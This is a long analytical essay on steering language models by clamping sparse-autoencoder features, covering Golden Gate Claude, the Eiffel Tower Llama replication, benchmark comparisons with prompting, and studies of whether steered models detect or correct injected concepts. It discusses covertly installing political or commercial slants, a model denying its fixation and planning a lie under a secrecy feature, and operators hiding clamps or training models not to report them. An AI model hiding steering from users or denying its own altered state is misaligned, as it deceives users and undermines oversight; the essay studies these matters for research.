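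The sycophancy example matters more for the question of installed agendas, because the clamp changed the model's attitude to the user rather than its topic. By default, Claude 3 Sonnet politely explained that "Stop and smell the roses" goes back to at least the 1800s. With the feature at five times its maximum, it called the saying brilliant and predicted that it would go down in history. The model no longer mentioned the saying's age, although nobody had removed that knowledge. A user who did not know the saying would have seen some rather excessive flattery, but no odd references to a bridge that might arouse suspicion.

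Clamping can also lead a model to reveal information. When a user asks Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, it normally claims to have done so, even though the word is still in its input. Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature for inner conflict at twice its maximum just before the final answer, and the model gave the word and explained that it could not forget it. A feature for openness and honesty had a similar effect. Clamping a feature for secrecy had the opposite effect and led the model to plan a lie. Clamping one for unsafe code made it write a program that set aside one byte too few for a piece of text.

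The researchers also raised a feature for hatred and slurs to 20 times its maximum. The model alternated between racist abuse and disgust at what it had written, at one point calling itself a "deplorable bot". They found this unnerving and suggested that it reflected some sort of internal conflict. A simpler reading is that the clamp forces one direction but doesn't remove the model's trained tendency to object to such language, so the model objects once it has written the abuse.

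### A "precise, surgical change"

Anthropic called the clamp a "precise, surgical change" to the model's internal activations, and contrasted it with retraining and a system prompt (text an operator places before the user's messages).

The intervention was precise, since it changed one direction at one layer by a known amount, but its effects were widespread. The bridge appeared in recipes, pet names and the model's account of its own body, and the announcement warned users to expect unexpected, even jarring behavior. Anthropic did not compare the result with that of a system prompt. An instruction to mention the bridge at every opportunity might have produced many of the same answers, and the demonstration doesn't show how the two methods differ in strength or reliability.

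Mowshowitz also recounts a dispute over how Anthropic chose its examples. Two weeks before the paper appeared, the researcher Stephen Casper published ten predictions about it. Casper gave a 95% chance to experiments that pick out interpretable-looking features and turn them up or down, and low chances to any demonstration that SAEs beat existing tools at a practical task. All ten outcomes were the ones Casper had considered more likely, and Casper accused Anthropic of showing off cherry-picked examples. Mowshowitz thought this an unreasonable standard for a paper testing whether the method works at all. One of the paper's authors had assured him that there was no cherry-picking, and he took Anthropic's publication of 3,000 randomly chosen features as evidence that the findings were robust.

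Those random features answer only part of the objection, because they let readers check what a typical feature responds to but not what happens when someone clamps it. Templeton and colleagues say they chose the bridge feature and the three presented alongside it because they were straightforward to interpret, and that the four are not representative. Readers can't tell from the paper what share of the dictionary's features would produce such a clear effect, or how many the researchers tried that did nothing.

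The researcher Neel Nanda, also quoted by Mowshowitz, thought much of the excitement came from people who had never seen steering before. Nanda found the size of the model and the abstractness of some features impressive, but considered them a difference in degree. Turner and colleagues had already used steering to make GPT-2-XL fixate on weddings, which supports Nanda's view.

Anthropic also concluded that because changing a feature changes behavior, the features are likely to be a faithful part of how the model represents the world. The bridge clamp is weak support for this, because it shows only that a very large push along one direction is enough to produce talk about the bridge. It does not show whether Claude 3 Sonnet relies on that direction when it discusses the bridge normally. One could test this by setting the feature to zero during such a discussion and seeing what the model loses.

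Templeton and colleagues ran that kind of test on other features. They had the model complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and switched off its active features one at a time. The features that mattered most for the answer "Sacramento" were those for Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers. They call this example somewhat cherry-picked too, but it tests features at their natural values. It also shows that activation is a poor guide to importance, since only three of the ten most active features were among the ten that mattered most.

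Golden Gate Claude's amusing answers are little evidence of how well the model could still do other work. Anthropic later tested 29 features on a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge and found scores largely intact at steering factors between −5 and 5. But those features concerned social bias and political ideology, and no comparable figure exists for Golden Gate Claude.

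## How strong the effect is and how well it has been reproduced

Nobody outside Anthropic can clamp features in Claude 3 Sonnet, so the closest thing to a measurement of Golden Gate Claude comes from an imitation in another model. A year and a half after the demonstration, Louapre (2025) knew of no public reproduction. In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, he tried to give the open model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct a fixation on the Eiffel Tower. He partly succeeded, but a short written instruction worked far better.

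### The Eiffel Tower Llama

Other researchers had already trained SAEs on this model and published them. Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can look up features and steer with them, listed one feature at layer 15 of 32 that was clearly about the tower. Its highest value on sample text was 4.77.

In a few trials by hand, Louapre found that the effect was sensitive to strength and that no single strength suited both of his prompts. When he added the feature's direction at a strength of 8 and asked the model who it was, it claimed to be a large metal structure. At 11, the same question produced repetitive gibberish. When he asked for ideas for starting a business, a strength of 8 had no obvious effect, except perhaps a vaguely French flavor, and a strength of 11 produced a clear mention of the tower.

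He then tested a range of strengths, each on 50 prompts. Another language model, GPT-OSS, scored every answer from 0 to 2 for mentioning the tower, following the user's instruction and fluency. The results fell into three ranges. The third column of the table compares the push with the typical length of the residual stream vector at that layer, which is about 15. The last row covers the strengths needed to match Anthropic's multiples, which Louapre tried only informally.

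| Strength | Multiple of the feature's maximum | Push relative to the stream | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | Below 1 | Below a third | Like the ordinary model |
| 5 to 10 | 1 to 2 | A third to two thirds | The tower appears and quality falls |
| Above 10 | Above 2 | Above two thirds | Mostly gibberish, such as "E E E E E" |
| 25 to 50 | 5 to 10 | About 1.7 to 3.3 | Almost always gibberish |

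Within the middle range, the change was abrupt and occurred mostly between 7 and 9. Even at a fixed strength, some prompts gave good answers while others failed completely.

To pick the best strength, one has to combine the three scores. Louapre took both the scores and the way of combining them from *AxBench*, which uses the harmonic mean:

$$H = \frac{3}{1/s_1 + 1/s_2 + 1/s_3}$$

If any of the three scores is zero, $H$ counts as zero. An answer that scores 2, 2 and 0 has an ordinary average of 1.33 but a harmonic mean of 0. The harmonic mean suits this comparison because a model can easily do well on two measures by giving up on the third. The unsteered model is fluent and follows instructions but never mentions the tower, and it would have ranked first by the ordinary average.

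The best strength by this measure was 8.5, a push slightly more than half as long as the stream itself. Louapre tested it on 400 new prompts, with longer answers. The average scores were 1.03 for mentioning the tower, 1.35 for following the instruction and 0.78 for fluency, and the combined score was 0.44. For comparison, the ordinary model scored 1.67, with a fluency of 1.55, when he gave it a system prompt telling it to refer to the tower in every response.

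The steered model's combined score is lower than any of its three averages because $H$ is calculated separately for each answer, and many answers scored zero on at least one measure. An answer without a zero has an $H$ of at least 1, so an average of 0.44 means that at least 56% of the answers had a zero. The concept score also suggests uneven results. Each answer can score at most 2, so an average of 1.03 means the judge found some trace of the tower in at least half the answers. These figures don't show an effect close to the "almost any query" in Anthropic's announcement.

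### Attempts to improve it

Louapre next used clamping instead of adding, at the same strength of 8.5. The model mentioned the tower more, and its fluency and instruction following did not get worse.

It isn't obvious why clamping improved the concept score. Clamping and adding differ only on text that is already about the tower, where adding 8.5 can take the feature to about 13.3. If avoiding such extremes were the whole explanation, we would expect fluency to improve, but the improvement was in the concept score. Louapre suspects that other features in the model suppress an overactive concept, and that clamping counteracts them. In some answers, the model claimed to be the tower and then took it back, which is consistent with this idea, but he has not tested it.

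*AxBench* found the opposite on Google's Gemma 2 models, where clamping scored 0.088 on average and adding scored 0.165. Clamping scored about 0.06 on the smaller model and about 0.12 on the larger one, while adding scored nearly the same on both. The better method may therefore depend on the model, and Louapre tried only one model and one concept.

Changing how the model samples its words also helped. Louapre applied a mild repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared in the answer, and reduced the temperature, which makes the model pick less likely tokens less often. Fluency clearly improved, and the other two scores held up. *AxBench* did not use a repetition penalty because ordinary users rarely set one. That is a fair reason for a benchmark, but a company steering its own product could choose these settings.

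The last attempt used several features at once. Louapre found 19 features for the Eiffel Tower across seven layers and kept the eight in layers 11 to 23, where he expected more abstract concepts. Trying every combination of eight strengths would have taken far too long, so he used Bayesian optimization, which chooses each new combination using a statistical estimate built from earlier results. Steering with two features or with all eight improved fluency and instruction following a little, but the tower came up slightly less often. The combined score was marginally better than with one feature, and for about 20% of prompts the answer still scored zero on at least one measure.

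The eight features may be near duplicates, or the search may have missed the best combination because the scores were very noisy. The result does not count against Templeton and colleagues' suspicion that a lone feature needs an extreme value because the features that usually activate with it are missing, since Louapre did not test that idea. He kept only features about the tower itself and discarded those for Paris, towers in general and famous landmarks, which a real passage about the tower would activate.

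Others have had more success combining features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* found that features whose directions resembled a direction trained to detect a behavior often steered about as well as the features most strongly correlated with that behavior, even when their own correlations were weaker. Across several tasks and steering methods, choosing the most strongly correlated features was not the best option.

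### AxBench: steering against prompting

Results for one concept in one small model can't show how well feature steering works in general. *AxBench*, released in January 2025 by a group mostly at Stanford, tested 500 concepts at each of two layers in two Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. The concepts came from Neuronpedia's labels for published SAE features. For each concept, the researchers steered the model at 14 strengths while it answered ten ordinary instructions. GPT-4o mini scored the answers, and the researchers chose the strength that did best on five of the instructions and reported its score on the other five.

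For the prompting baseline, another language model wrote a prompt telling Gemma to bring up the concept even where it seemed out of context. Prompting averaged 0.894 out of 2, and SAE steering averaged 0.165. By the same arithmetic as before, at most about one SAE-steered answer in six scored above zero on all three measures. Prompting scores rose with model size, from about 0.7 to about 1.07, but SAE steering scores did not.

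Contrast vectors scored 0.239. They had done worse than features in the small comparison by Templeton and colleagues, but here each vector came from 72 examples with the concept and 72 without it, instead of one or two. All of these methods scored much lower than the 0.615 of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of extra weights. A new method from the same group, which trains a single direction to both detect and produce a concept, came closest to LoRA at 0.543.

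The labels partly explain the low SAE score. *AxBench* acknowledges that automatically written labels lean toward particular words and miss more abstract concepts. If a label is wrong, the feature is tested on a concept it does not represent, while the prompt names the concept directly. The task is also especially hard to do gracefully, because the model must force a topic into unrelated answers, as Golden Gate Claude did. A bias that only has to appear when a relevant subject comes up might harm the answers less.

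### Two replies in defense of SAEs

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* attributes the poor *AxBench* results to the choice of features. To compute a feature's output score, the researchers gave the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", turned the feature up by ten times the highest activation on that text, and measured how likely and how highly ranked the feature's associated tokens became. This takes one pass through the model per feature. They then repeated the *AxBench* test on the larger Gemma model without the features that had low output scores. The table compares their results with the original ones.

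| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Contrast vector | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE features, original test | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, repeated test, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features, repeated test, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The gain is real, but filtering accounts for only part of it. At layer 31, the score rose from 0.140 to 0.387 before the researchers removed any features, and filtering then added less than 0.1. They suggest that the repeat gave different results because they sampled different instructions or because the judge's scores are unstable. Either explanation would be a reason to distrust small differences on this benchmark.

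The comparison is also uneven because the filtered score covers only the concepts whose features passed, while the scores for LoRA and prompting cover all the concepts. In a random sample from every layer, a much looser threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of features. Someone who wants to steer toward a particular concept may therefore find that its feature has been filtered out.

In the second reply, *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the labels. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, on subjects such as cooking, law and sports, where users tag their own posts by topic. They labelled a feature "baseball" if it fired often in posts tagged "baseball" and rarely in others. They kept up to 50 of the best matches per forum, leaving out rare tags and features with very low output scores.

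They also tuned the strength separately for each feature, using 20 instructions. They say this differs from *AxBench*, but *AxBench* also describes choosing a strength for each concept. The larger set of instructions probably made their choice of strength more reliable.

On several forums, the SAE features matched LoRA's score. On the concept score alone, they scored nearly as high as prompting, so most of the labels correctly described what the features do. Removing the output score from the procedure made little difference, which suggests that good labels contributed more to the result than the first reply implies. Jørgensen and Hansen also found cases where the judge gave a concept score of 0 to text that plainly contained the concept, so some of the zeros in these benchmarks are the judge's mistakes.

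Jørgensen and Hansen claim in their subtitle that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines". The SAEs did outperform contrast vectors, but not prompting, which also improved when the labels were simplified. Jørgensen and Hansen think other methods will struggle to match prompting in a model trained to follow instructions. They describe feature steering as a controlled way of damaging the model, more useful for research than in a product.

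For well-chosen features, the replies together raise SAE steering from about a fifth of prompting's score to roughly half on the larger Gemma model. Anyone who controls the system prompt and only wants a model to keep mentioning something would do better to write an instruction. A clamp is more attractive to someone who can't use the prompt or doesn't want to leave the instruction in writing.

### What steering does to the rest of the model

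These benchmarks measure whether an answer reads well and addresses the request, but not whether it is correct. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) tested correctness with 171 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. It used Goodfire's Auto Steer, which takes a description of a behavior, finds features that distinguish examples of it from other text, and sets their values. The 14 behaviors included being funny, formal, empathetic and misleading. The models had to write out their reasoning before answering, and a language model rated the reasoning for coherence and for how well it showed the behavior.

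| Model and method | Behavior (1–5) | Coherence (1–5) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, no steering | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64% |
| Llama 8B, instruction | 2.98 | 4.63 | 66% |
| Llama 8B, Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46% |
| Llama 70B, no steering | 3.09 | 4.95 | 86% |
| Llama 70B, instruction | 3.11 | 4.95 | 87% |
| Llama 70B, Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73% |

Unlike in the concept tests, steering produced more of the behavior here than the instruction did. But steering lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points on the small model and 13 on the large one, while the instruction did not lower it at all.

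The loss of accuracy varied a lot between behaviors. Steering the small model to be concise left its accuracy at 61%. Steering it to be educational and accessible cut accuracy to 25%, the level expected from guessing among four options. Adding an instruction to be educational brought accuracy back up to 51%. The researchers take this as evidence that the steering itself does the harm, since the instruction alone did not. Some of the lost accuracy also came from answers that did not follow the required format, which counted as wrong.

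Sprejer and colleagues used only the tool's default strength, so a gentler setting might have kept more of the accuracy. Other results suggest that it would. In Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), Claude 3 Sonnet's exam scores did not drop much at steering strengths between −5 and 5. *Feature Extraction and Steering for Enhanced Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) used features to improve reasoning. In a version of Llama 8B trained for reasoning, accuracy peaked at one strength and declined above it, and at very high strengths many answers were meaningless.

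The damage does not seem to depend on the subject of the feature. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), turning up a feature for refusal made Phi, a small model, harder to trick into answering harmful requests, but lowered its scores on several standard benchmarks. Turning up an unrelated feature for philosophy also lowered them. The researchers suggest steering only when a prompt calls for it, which would leave answers to other prompts unaffected but would not help with a fixation that is meant to appear everywhere.

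Goyal and Daumé (2026) found in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* that steering can look selective in standard tests but still have unintended effects when conditions change.

### Why did Claude stay fluent?

Claude 3 Sonnet still wrote well-formed sentences with the bridge feature clamped to ten times its maximum activation, and Templeton and colleagues typically saw nonsense only at around 100 times. The Llama model began to break down at about twice the maximum and produced almost nothing but gibberish above four times. Louapre could not explain the difference, and nobody seems to have tested an explanation since.

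The layers are probably not the reason, since both were near the middle of their models. The choice between clamping and adding probably isn't either, because it hardly matters at such strengths.

Measuring a clamp in multiples of the feature's maximum may be misleading. The multiple shows how far the feature is from its ordinary range, but the later layers respond to how large the push is compared with everything else in the stream. The tower feature's maximum is about a third of the stream's typical length. At ten times that, the push is more than three times as long as the stream, and after rescaling the later layers receive little except the tower. If the bridge feature's maximum were only 5% of the stream's length, a clamp at ten times the maximum would be half as long as the stream, which is close to the best setting for Llama.

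The bridge feature might be small in this sense for two reasons. Anthropic's sparsity penalty makes its SAEs underestimate how strongly features are active. Its dictionary was also very large, so many features may share the content of a passage about the bridge. Outsiders can't check the ratio because Anthropic's scale depends on the number of dimensions in Claude's residual stream, and the architecture is not public.

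Model size could also explain the difference. Claude 3 Sonnet is presumably much larger than an 8-billion-parameter model, and larger models may recover better from a disturbance. The 70B Llama in Sprejer and colleagues' test lost less coherence than the 8B one, and clamping worked better on the larger Gemma than on the smaller one. But Auto Steer may have pushed the two Llama models by different amounts, and adding SAE features worked no better on the larger Gemma.

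Part of the difference could also come from how the features and answers were selected. Anthropic chose the bridge from millions of features because it was easy to interpret, while Louapre had one candidate at his chosen layer. He scored answers to 400 prompts that he had not picked for their results, whereas the evidence for Claude's fluency is published examples and answers that users chose to post. Claude with the feature clamped at ten times its maximum activation might also have failed on many of those 400 prompts.

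Researchers could separate the first two explanations by clamping comparable features in open models of several sizes and recording the size of the push as a fraction of the length of the residual stream vector. If the units explain the difference, models of every size should break down at about the same fraction. If larger models are more robust, they should stay fluent at fractions that make smaller ones repeat themselves.

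## Whether the model notices that it is being steered

Golden Gate Claude occasionally seemed to realize that its answers had gone wrong. *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, describes a user asking for an apple pie recipe that left out the bridge. The model got through a few steps and then wrote that after 30 minutes of baking "the iconic orange bridge will come into view". It continued "Whoops, let me start over", and then wrote that it had no valid way to picture making an apple pie without the bridge.

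If steered models reliably noticed and reported a clamp, it would be hard to clamp a feature in secret. But Transformer also reports that Golden Gate Claude mostly seemed unaware of its own strangeness and at times denied the fixation. When riceissa asked why it kept mentioning the bridge, it replied, "You're absolutely right, I don't actually keep mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge." It added that its first response had only described views of the bridge. Much later, after the user had pointed out the fixation several times, it conceded that it "clearly cannot resist" the subject. That admission is weak evidence that the model noticed, since the user had just told it what it was doing.

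Claude 3 Sonnet criticized itself most harshly when its hatred feature was clamped, and it kept condemning its own racist abuse. Mowshowitz writes in *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper* that he would not have predicted this, but that it makes sense given how Anthropic had fine-tuned the model. The model objected only to the abuse, though, and nothing Templeton and colleagues report suggests that it suspected tampering.

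### Two ways a model could notice

A model can notice that something is wrong by reading its own output, without any access to its activations. If its pie recipe mentions the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, it can recognize that the bridge is out of place much as it would in someone else's recipe. The layers after the clamp might also respond directly to the altered activations, for example because a concept is strongly active when nothing in the conversation explains it.

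A model that notices steering only by reading its own output can't catch a hidden agenda if the text looks normal, but one that detects the altered activations might still report the clamp.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) counts a model's awareness of its internal state as introspection only if the model didn't infer that state from its own output. A model steered to obsess about a concept may recognize its obsession after a few sentences, but it could have inferred this from what it had written. The apple pie episode fits this description well, since the model apologized after the bridge had appeared in the recipe. According to Transformer, the episode led Lindsey to ask whether a model could also detect the internal cause of its odd behavior.

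Researchers can't tell from transcripts alone which route a model uses. They have to remove one of the routes, either by giving the odd text to an unsteered model or by asking a steered model about its state before it has written anything odd.

### How often a steered model corrects itself

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, counted how often open models catch themselves when steered off topic. They asked five models from the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families 38 everyday questions, such as how to fold a fitted sheet or solve a quadratic equation. While a model answered, they added the direction of one SAE feature to the residual stream at every token. They picked the feature at random, excluding the 100 most active on ordinary answers to that question, so that the steering would pull the answer away from the subject.

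The researchers also tuned the steering strength for each feature, aiming for an average first-attempt score of about 30 out of 100. Claude 4.5 Haiku divided each answer into attempts and scored them. It counted a new attempt only where the text explicitly started over, with a phrase such as "Wait, that's not right." An answer that drifted back to the question without comment did not count as a correction.

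In one example, Llama-3.3-70B had to explain how to calculate probability while the researchers turned up a feature for body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a fairly good explanation of probability. The first attempt scored 0 and the second 75. The steering stayed on during the second attempt, which included a stray reference to Snell's law, a rule from optics.

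Llama-3.3-70B started over in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers, and in 3.8% it started over and improved. The four smaller models did so in less than 1% of their answers. No model started over in the 7,892 answers without steering, so the steering must have caused the restarts. Four other language models, used as judges, also ranked Llama-3.3-70B well ahead. It is the largest of the five, but its training also differs, so size may not be the reason.

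| Llama-3.3-70B | Started over | Started over and improved |
|---|---|---|
| Steered | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| Steered, with an instruction to watch for drift | 31.7% | 14.8% |
| Steered, 26 selected features set to zero | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| Steered, 26 random features set to zero | 7.9% | 4.2% |

The instruction in the second row told the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic. This made restarts about four times as common, but about half of the restarts still failed to improve the answer. Other instructions, including one that named the steered feature and told the model to ignore it, helped less on average across the five models.

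McKenzie and colleagues identified 26 features that might be involved in self-correction by comparing the model's activations on correct question-answer pairs with its activations on shuffled pairs. Setting these features to zero during steering cut successful restarts by about a quarter, but zeroing random features that were active about as often and as strongly did not reduce successful restarts.

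About half of the 26 features fire more on shuffled pairs and half on correct ones, and removing either subset reduced restarts. One feature is labeled as relating to the acknowledgments sections of academic papers. The effect is less certain outside the original questions. On 20 new ones, zeroing all 26 features lowered the rate of successful restarts from 5.0% to 3.8%, but with about 240 answers in each condition, this is a drop from 12 answers to 9. The features seem to contribute to restarts, but they don't seem to be a dedicated detector that someone could cleanly switch off.

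Restarts also depend on steering strength, and were most common slightly below the strength the researchers had aimed for. With weaker steering there was less to correct, and with stronger steering the text broke down into repetition. When the researchers set strength on a common scale instead of tuning it to each feature, successful restarts peaked at only 1.0% of answers.

### Does the correction come from the text?

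McKenzie and colleagues ran two controls to test what produces the corrections. In the first, they took the opening 500 to 2,000 characters of steered, off-topic answers and gave them to Llama-3.3-70B as the start of its own answer, with steering off. The model started over in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. With steering on, it started over in 2% to 3% of cases on the same questions, and about half of those restarts improved the answer.

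So off-topic text is enough to trigger a restart, even without altered activations. If anything, steering seems to make the model less likely to notice the problem. The comparison exaggerates this a little, because it uses only questions on which the steered model wrote a long stretch of off-topic text and excludes those where it corrected itself early. But nothing in the comparison suggests that altered activations help the model notice.

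The other control tests whether the on-topic text a model writes after a restart helps it stay on topic, since the steering continues and would otherwise be expected to make it drift again. For 447 successful restarts, the researchers compared three kinds of steered text, which a simpler judge scored for relevance. Steered text scored 8.7 on its own, 30.4 when it followed an on-topic passage written without steering, and 54.5 when the model had written it after correcting itself.

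On-topic context therefore accounts for 21.8 points of the 45.8-point improvement, a little less than half. McKenzie and colleagues suggest several explanations for the rest. For example, the model's own correction may be a more effective reminder than a generic passage, or the act of correcting may engage an internal mechanism that resists the steering.

Some of the gap may be due to how the cases were selected. The 54.5 averages only the 447 cases in which the second attempt turned out better than the first, whereas the continuations in the other conditions were not filtered this way. A fairer test would include the restarts that failed.

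These results hold for directions that did not come from an SAE. Vectors made from the titles of random Wikipedia articles produced successful restarts in 3.6% of 278 answers. However, the choice of layer may make self-correction look more common than it would be at another layer. The SAE for Llama-3.3-70B came from layer 50, but the researchers steered at layer 33, partly because the corrections there were easier to interpret.

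### Asking a model about an injected concept

In experiments that first appeared in October 2025, Lindsey asked a Claude model directly whether it noticed steering. Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations and would do so on half the trials, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On some trials, Lindsey added a vector for a particular word to the residual stream, starting just before the question and continuing through the reply.

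Lindsey made the vector by giving the model the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the word, recording the activations just before the reply, and subtracting the average activations for other words. This is activation steering with a contrast vector. The main difference from Golden Gate Claude is that Lindsey asked the model about the steering itself.

An answer counted as a success only if the model said yes, named the concept, did both coherently, and reported the injection before mentioning the injected word. The last condition matters most because a model that reports an injection before any sign of the concept appears in its text can't have learned of it by reading that text.

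Lindsey tested nine production models, including Claude 3 Sonnet, the model behind Golden Gate Claude. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding on about 20% of trials at the best strength and the best layer, which was roughly two thirds of the way through the model. Among the others, more capable models weren't consistently better. None of the nine reported an injection in 100 trials without one.

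The vectors don't seem to just push the model toward saying yes, because it did not say yes more often when Lindsey injected them while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no. Lindsey also tested whether the model said yes because this was the easiest way to bring up the injected word. When the prompt invited it to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, it still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials.

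The failures resemble Golden Gate Claude's behavior more closely than the successes do. At low strengths, the model usually detected nothing. In one trial with the vector for "ocean", it denied detecting an injected thought, then added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." At high strengths, the concept dominated the reply. With "vegetables", the model replied that fruits and vegetables were good for it. Sometimes, especially when Lindsey injected the vector at a later layer, the model noticed the injection only after it had started talking about the concept.

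The model's answers also depended on whether the prompt explained that steering was possible. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", Opus 4.1 said yes on 42% of 50 trials with an injection, compared with 20% without one. But only two of the 50 answers suggested that it had detected the injected concept. Ordinary use would be much closer to this test than to the main experiment, since nobody would have told the user or the model that steering was possible.

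Another of Lindsey's experiments suggests that steering can make a model defend an odd statement. Lindsey inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's response and then asked whether it had meant to say it. The model normally said it was an accident. But if Lindsey had also injected the concept of bread into the activations before that word, the model tended to accept the word as intended, and it made up a reason for saying it. Under a clamp, the concept is present before every word the model writes, so a clamped model might be more likely to stand by a biased remark than to disown it, although Lindsey tested only single words.

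### Replications, criticisms and training

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the detection experiment in large open models and came to a more limited conclusion. The models often detected that something unusual had happened but could not reliably identify it. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete things such as an apple. They also needed fewer tokens to detect an injection than to name the right concept.

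Some of Lindsey's own results suggest the same thing. Opus 4.1 reported an injection in 9 of 100 trials with random vectors, which correspond to no known concept, though only at a higher strength. The words it named in those cases had no discernible pattern. One Claude variant, trained to refuse less, often reported injections that had not taken place, most commonly of "apple" and "elephant". Detecting a disturbance and identifying it seem to be separate abilities, and models that detect a disturbance without identifying it seem to make a plausible guess.

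Whether this kind of detection counts as introspection is disputed. One possible explanation, according to Lindsey, is an anomaly detector, a circuit that reacts when activations differ from what the context would predict. Such a circuit might not represent the model's thoughts in any richer sense. For someone trying to uncover a clamp, the finding about content matters much more than whether the detection counts as introspection. If a model detects a political clamp but reports an apple, the report warns investigators that something is clamped but misleads them about what it is.

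Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found that models detected injections at moderate rates, with no false alarms, across a variety of prompts. Detection was strongest when the model was playing the assistant character, so the ability seems to come largely from the training that follows pretraining. They traced it to features that respond to the injection and suppress later-layer features that would otherwise push the model to answer "No". Removing the model's tendency to refuse, or adding a trained vector, improved detection substantially, so a model may detect more than it reports by default.

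Models can also be trained directly to detect steering. After being trained to report injected concepts, a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters correctly identified "volcano", a concept that was not in that training. This is encouraging because small models had otherwise done badly. It also suggests that a developer could train a product to report steering, though an operator who wanted to hide a clamp would have no reason to do so and could presumably train the model not to report it.

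Training a model to imitate self-correction is less useful. McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on invented answers in which the speaker goes off topic, admits it and starts over. They trained it only on the correction in each answer, so that it would not learn to go off topic. When steered, the fine-tuned model started over more often, but the share of restarts that improved the answer did not rise. They tried only one training method, which did not include steering, so a better one might do more.

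### What an admission is worth as a warning

In these experiments, a restart or a correct report of an injection is strong evidence of steering, because it practically never happened without steering. Even a low rate could expose a clamp in a product with many users. If each steered answer had an independent 3.8% chance of a successful restart, the chance of at least one in 100 answers would be about 98%. In practice the answers would not be independent, and somebody would have to recognize the restart as a sign of tampering rather than an ordinary glitch.

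Restarts are harder to attribute to steering in models trained to reason at length, because these models often stop and correct themselves for ordinary reasons. McKenzie and colleagues note this to explain why restarts in Llama-3.3-70B are unusual. That model's restart rate without steering is zero, which does not apply to reasoning models.

A model's denial that it is being steered is much weaker evidence than a report that it is. Suppose a model reports a clamp 20% of the time when there is one and never when there isn't. Someone who starts with a 50% estimate that there is a clamp, and asks once, should lower it only to about 44% if the model reports nothing. The 20% figure is also generous, because it was the result for the best models at the best steering strength, after the prompt had explained the procedure.

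The main difficulty is that a political or commercial slant would look quite different from the steering in these experiments. McKenzie and colleagues deliberately chose features unrelated to the question. They also excluded the more abstract half of the labeled features, such as one for turning down a request diplomatically, because models struggle to recognize such steering as abnormal. An attitude toward taxation or a preference for one brand is more like the excluded features than like a feature for body positions steered during an answer about probability.

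In Lindsey's experiments, Opus 4.1 was best at detecting abstract nouns such as "justice", "betrayal" and "tradition", but it was looking for an injected word in a conversation that gave it no reason to think of one. If a user asks about a court ruling, the concept of justice should be active anyway, and a moderate increase in its activation would be much harder to tell from the model's normal response.

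A model is probably less likely to notice steering, whether from its output or its activations, when the slant is mild and relevant to the topic. A slightly one-sided answer to a political question wouldn't seem out of place to a human reader or to the model that wrote it. The change in activations is also smaller, and Lindsey's models usually missed weak injections, even of unrelated words. A direct test would steer a model gently toward one side of relevant questions and record whether it reported or corrected the slant. McKenzie and colleagues list steering toward harmful content and steering related to honesty among the cases they have yet to test. Until someone runs such tests, a model's failure to object is no reason to think that nobody has biased it.

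## Steering political and ideological answers

Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries contain several political features, which someone who wanted to slant the model politically would probably look for first. In an appendix, Templeton and colleagues list separate features for support for Donald Trump and his "Make America Great Again" movement, criticism of left-wing politics and Democrats, and criticism of right-wing politics and Republicans. Their list of features related to bias and misinformation includes one for phrases that portray the United States as the greatest country in the world. The appendix describes these features briefly but reports no steering with them.

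Finding such a feature shows that the model represents a view, not that it holds one. A wide range of training text includes writing by both Trump's supporters and his opponents, and the model has to tell them apart to predict what either will write next. Templeton and colleagues similarly distinguish between knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying. A feature for criticism of Democrats may only help the model recognize such criticism.

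### Anthropic's test of 29 features

Five months after the bridge demonstration, Anthropic published *Evaluating feature steering*, the main quantitative test of whether political features change a model's answers. It covered 29 features from the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, including features for left-wing ideologies, opposition to abortion, and the idea that immigrants take jobs from native workers, as well as six for neutrality, objectivity or balance. None of the four features above was among the 29, so the study doesn't show what the Trump feature would do.

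The researchers tried steering strengths from −20 to 20. For all 29 features, exam scores largely held up between −5 and 5 but fell sharply outside that range. A second exam, on biomedical research, gave a similar result. In one example of the decline in ordinary text, the researchers turned up a feature for awareness of gender bias and asked the model to complete a sentence about asking a nurse a question. At a strength of 5, it completed the sentence with "she" and commented on the history of the profession. At 12, it rambled about men in elementary school teaching and never completed the sentence.

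To measure political slant, the researchers gave the model multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration and recorded how often it chose the anti-abortion or anti-immigration answer. The table shows how these rates changed as the steering strength rose from −5 to 5. A dash means Anthropic's text gives no figure.

| Feature turned up | Anti-abortion answers | Anti-immigration answers |
|---|---|---|
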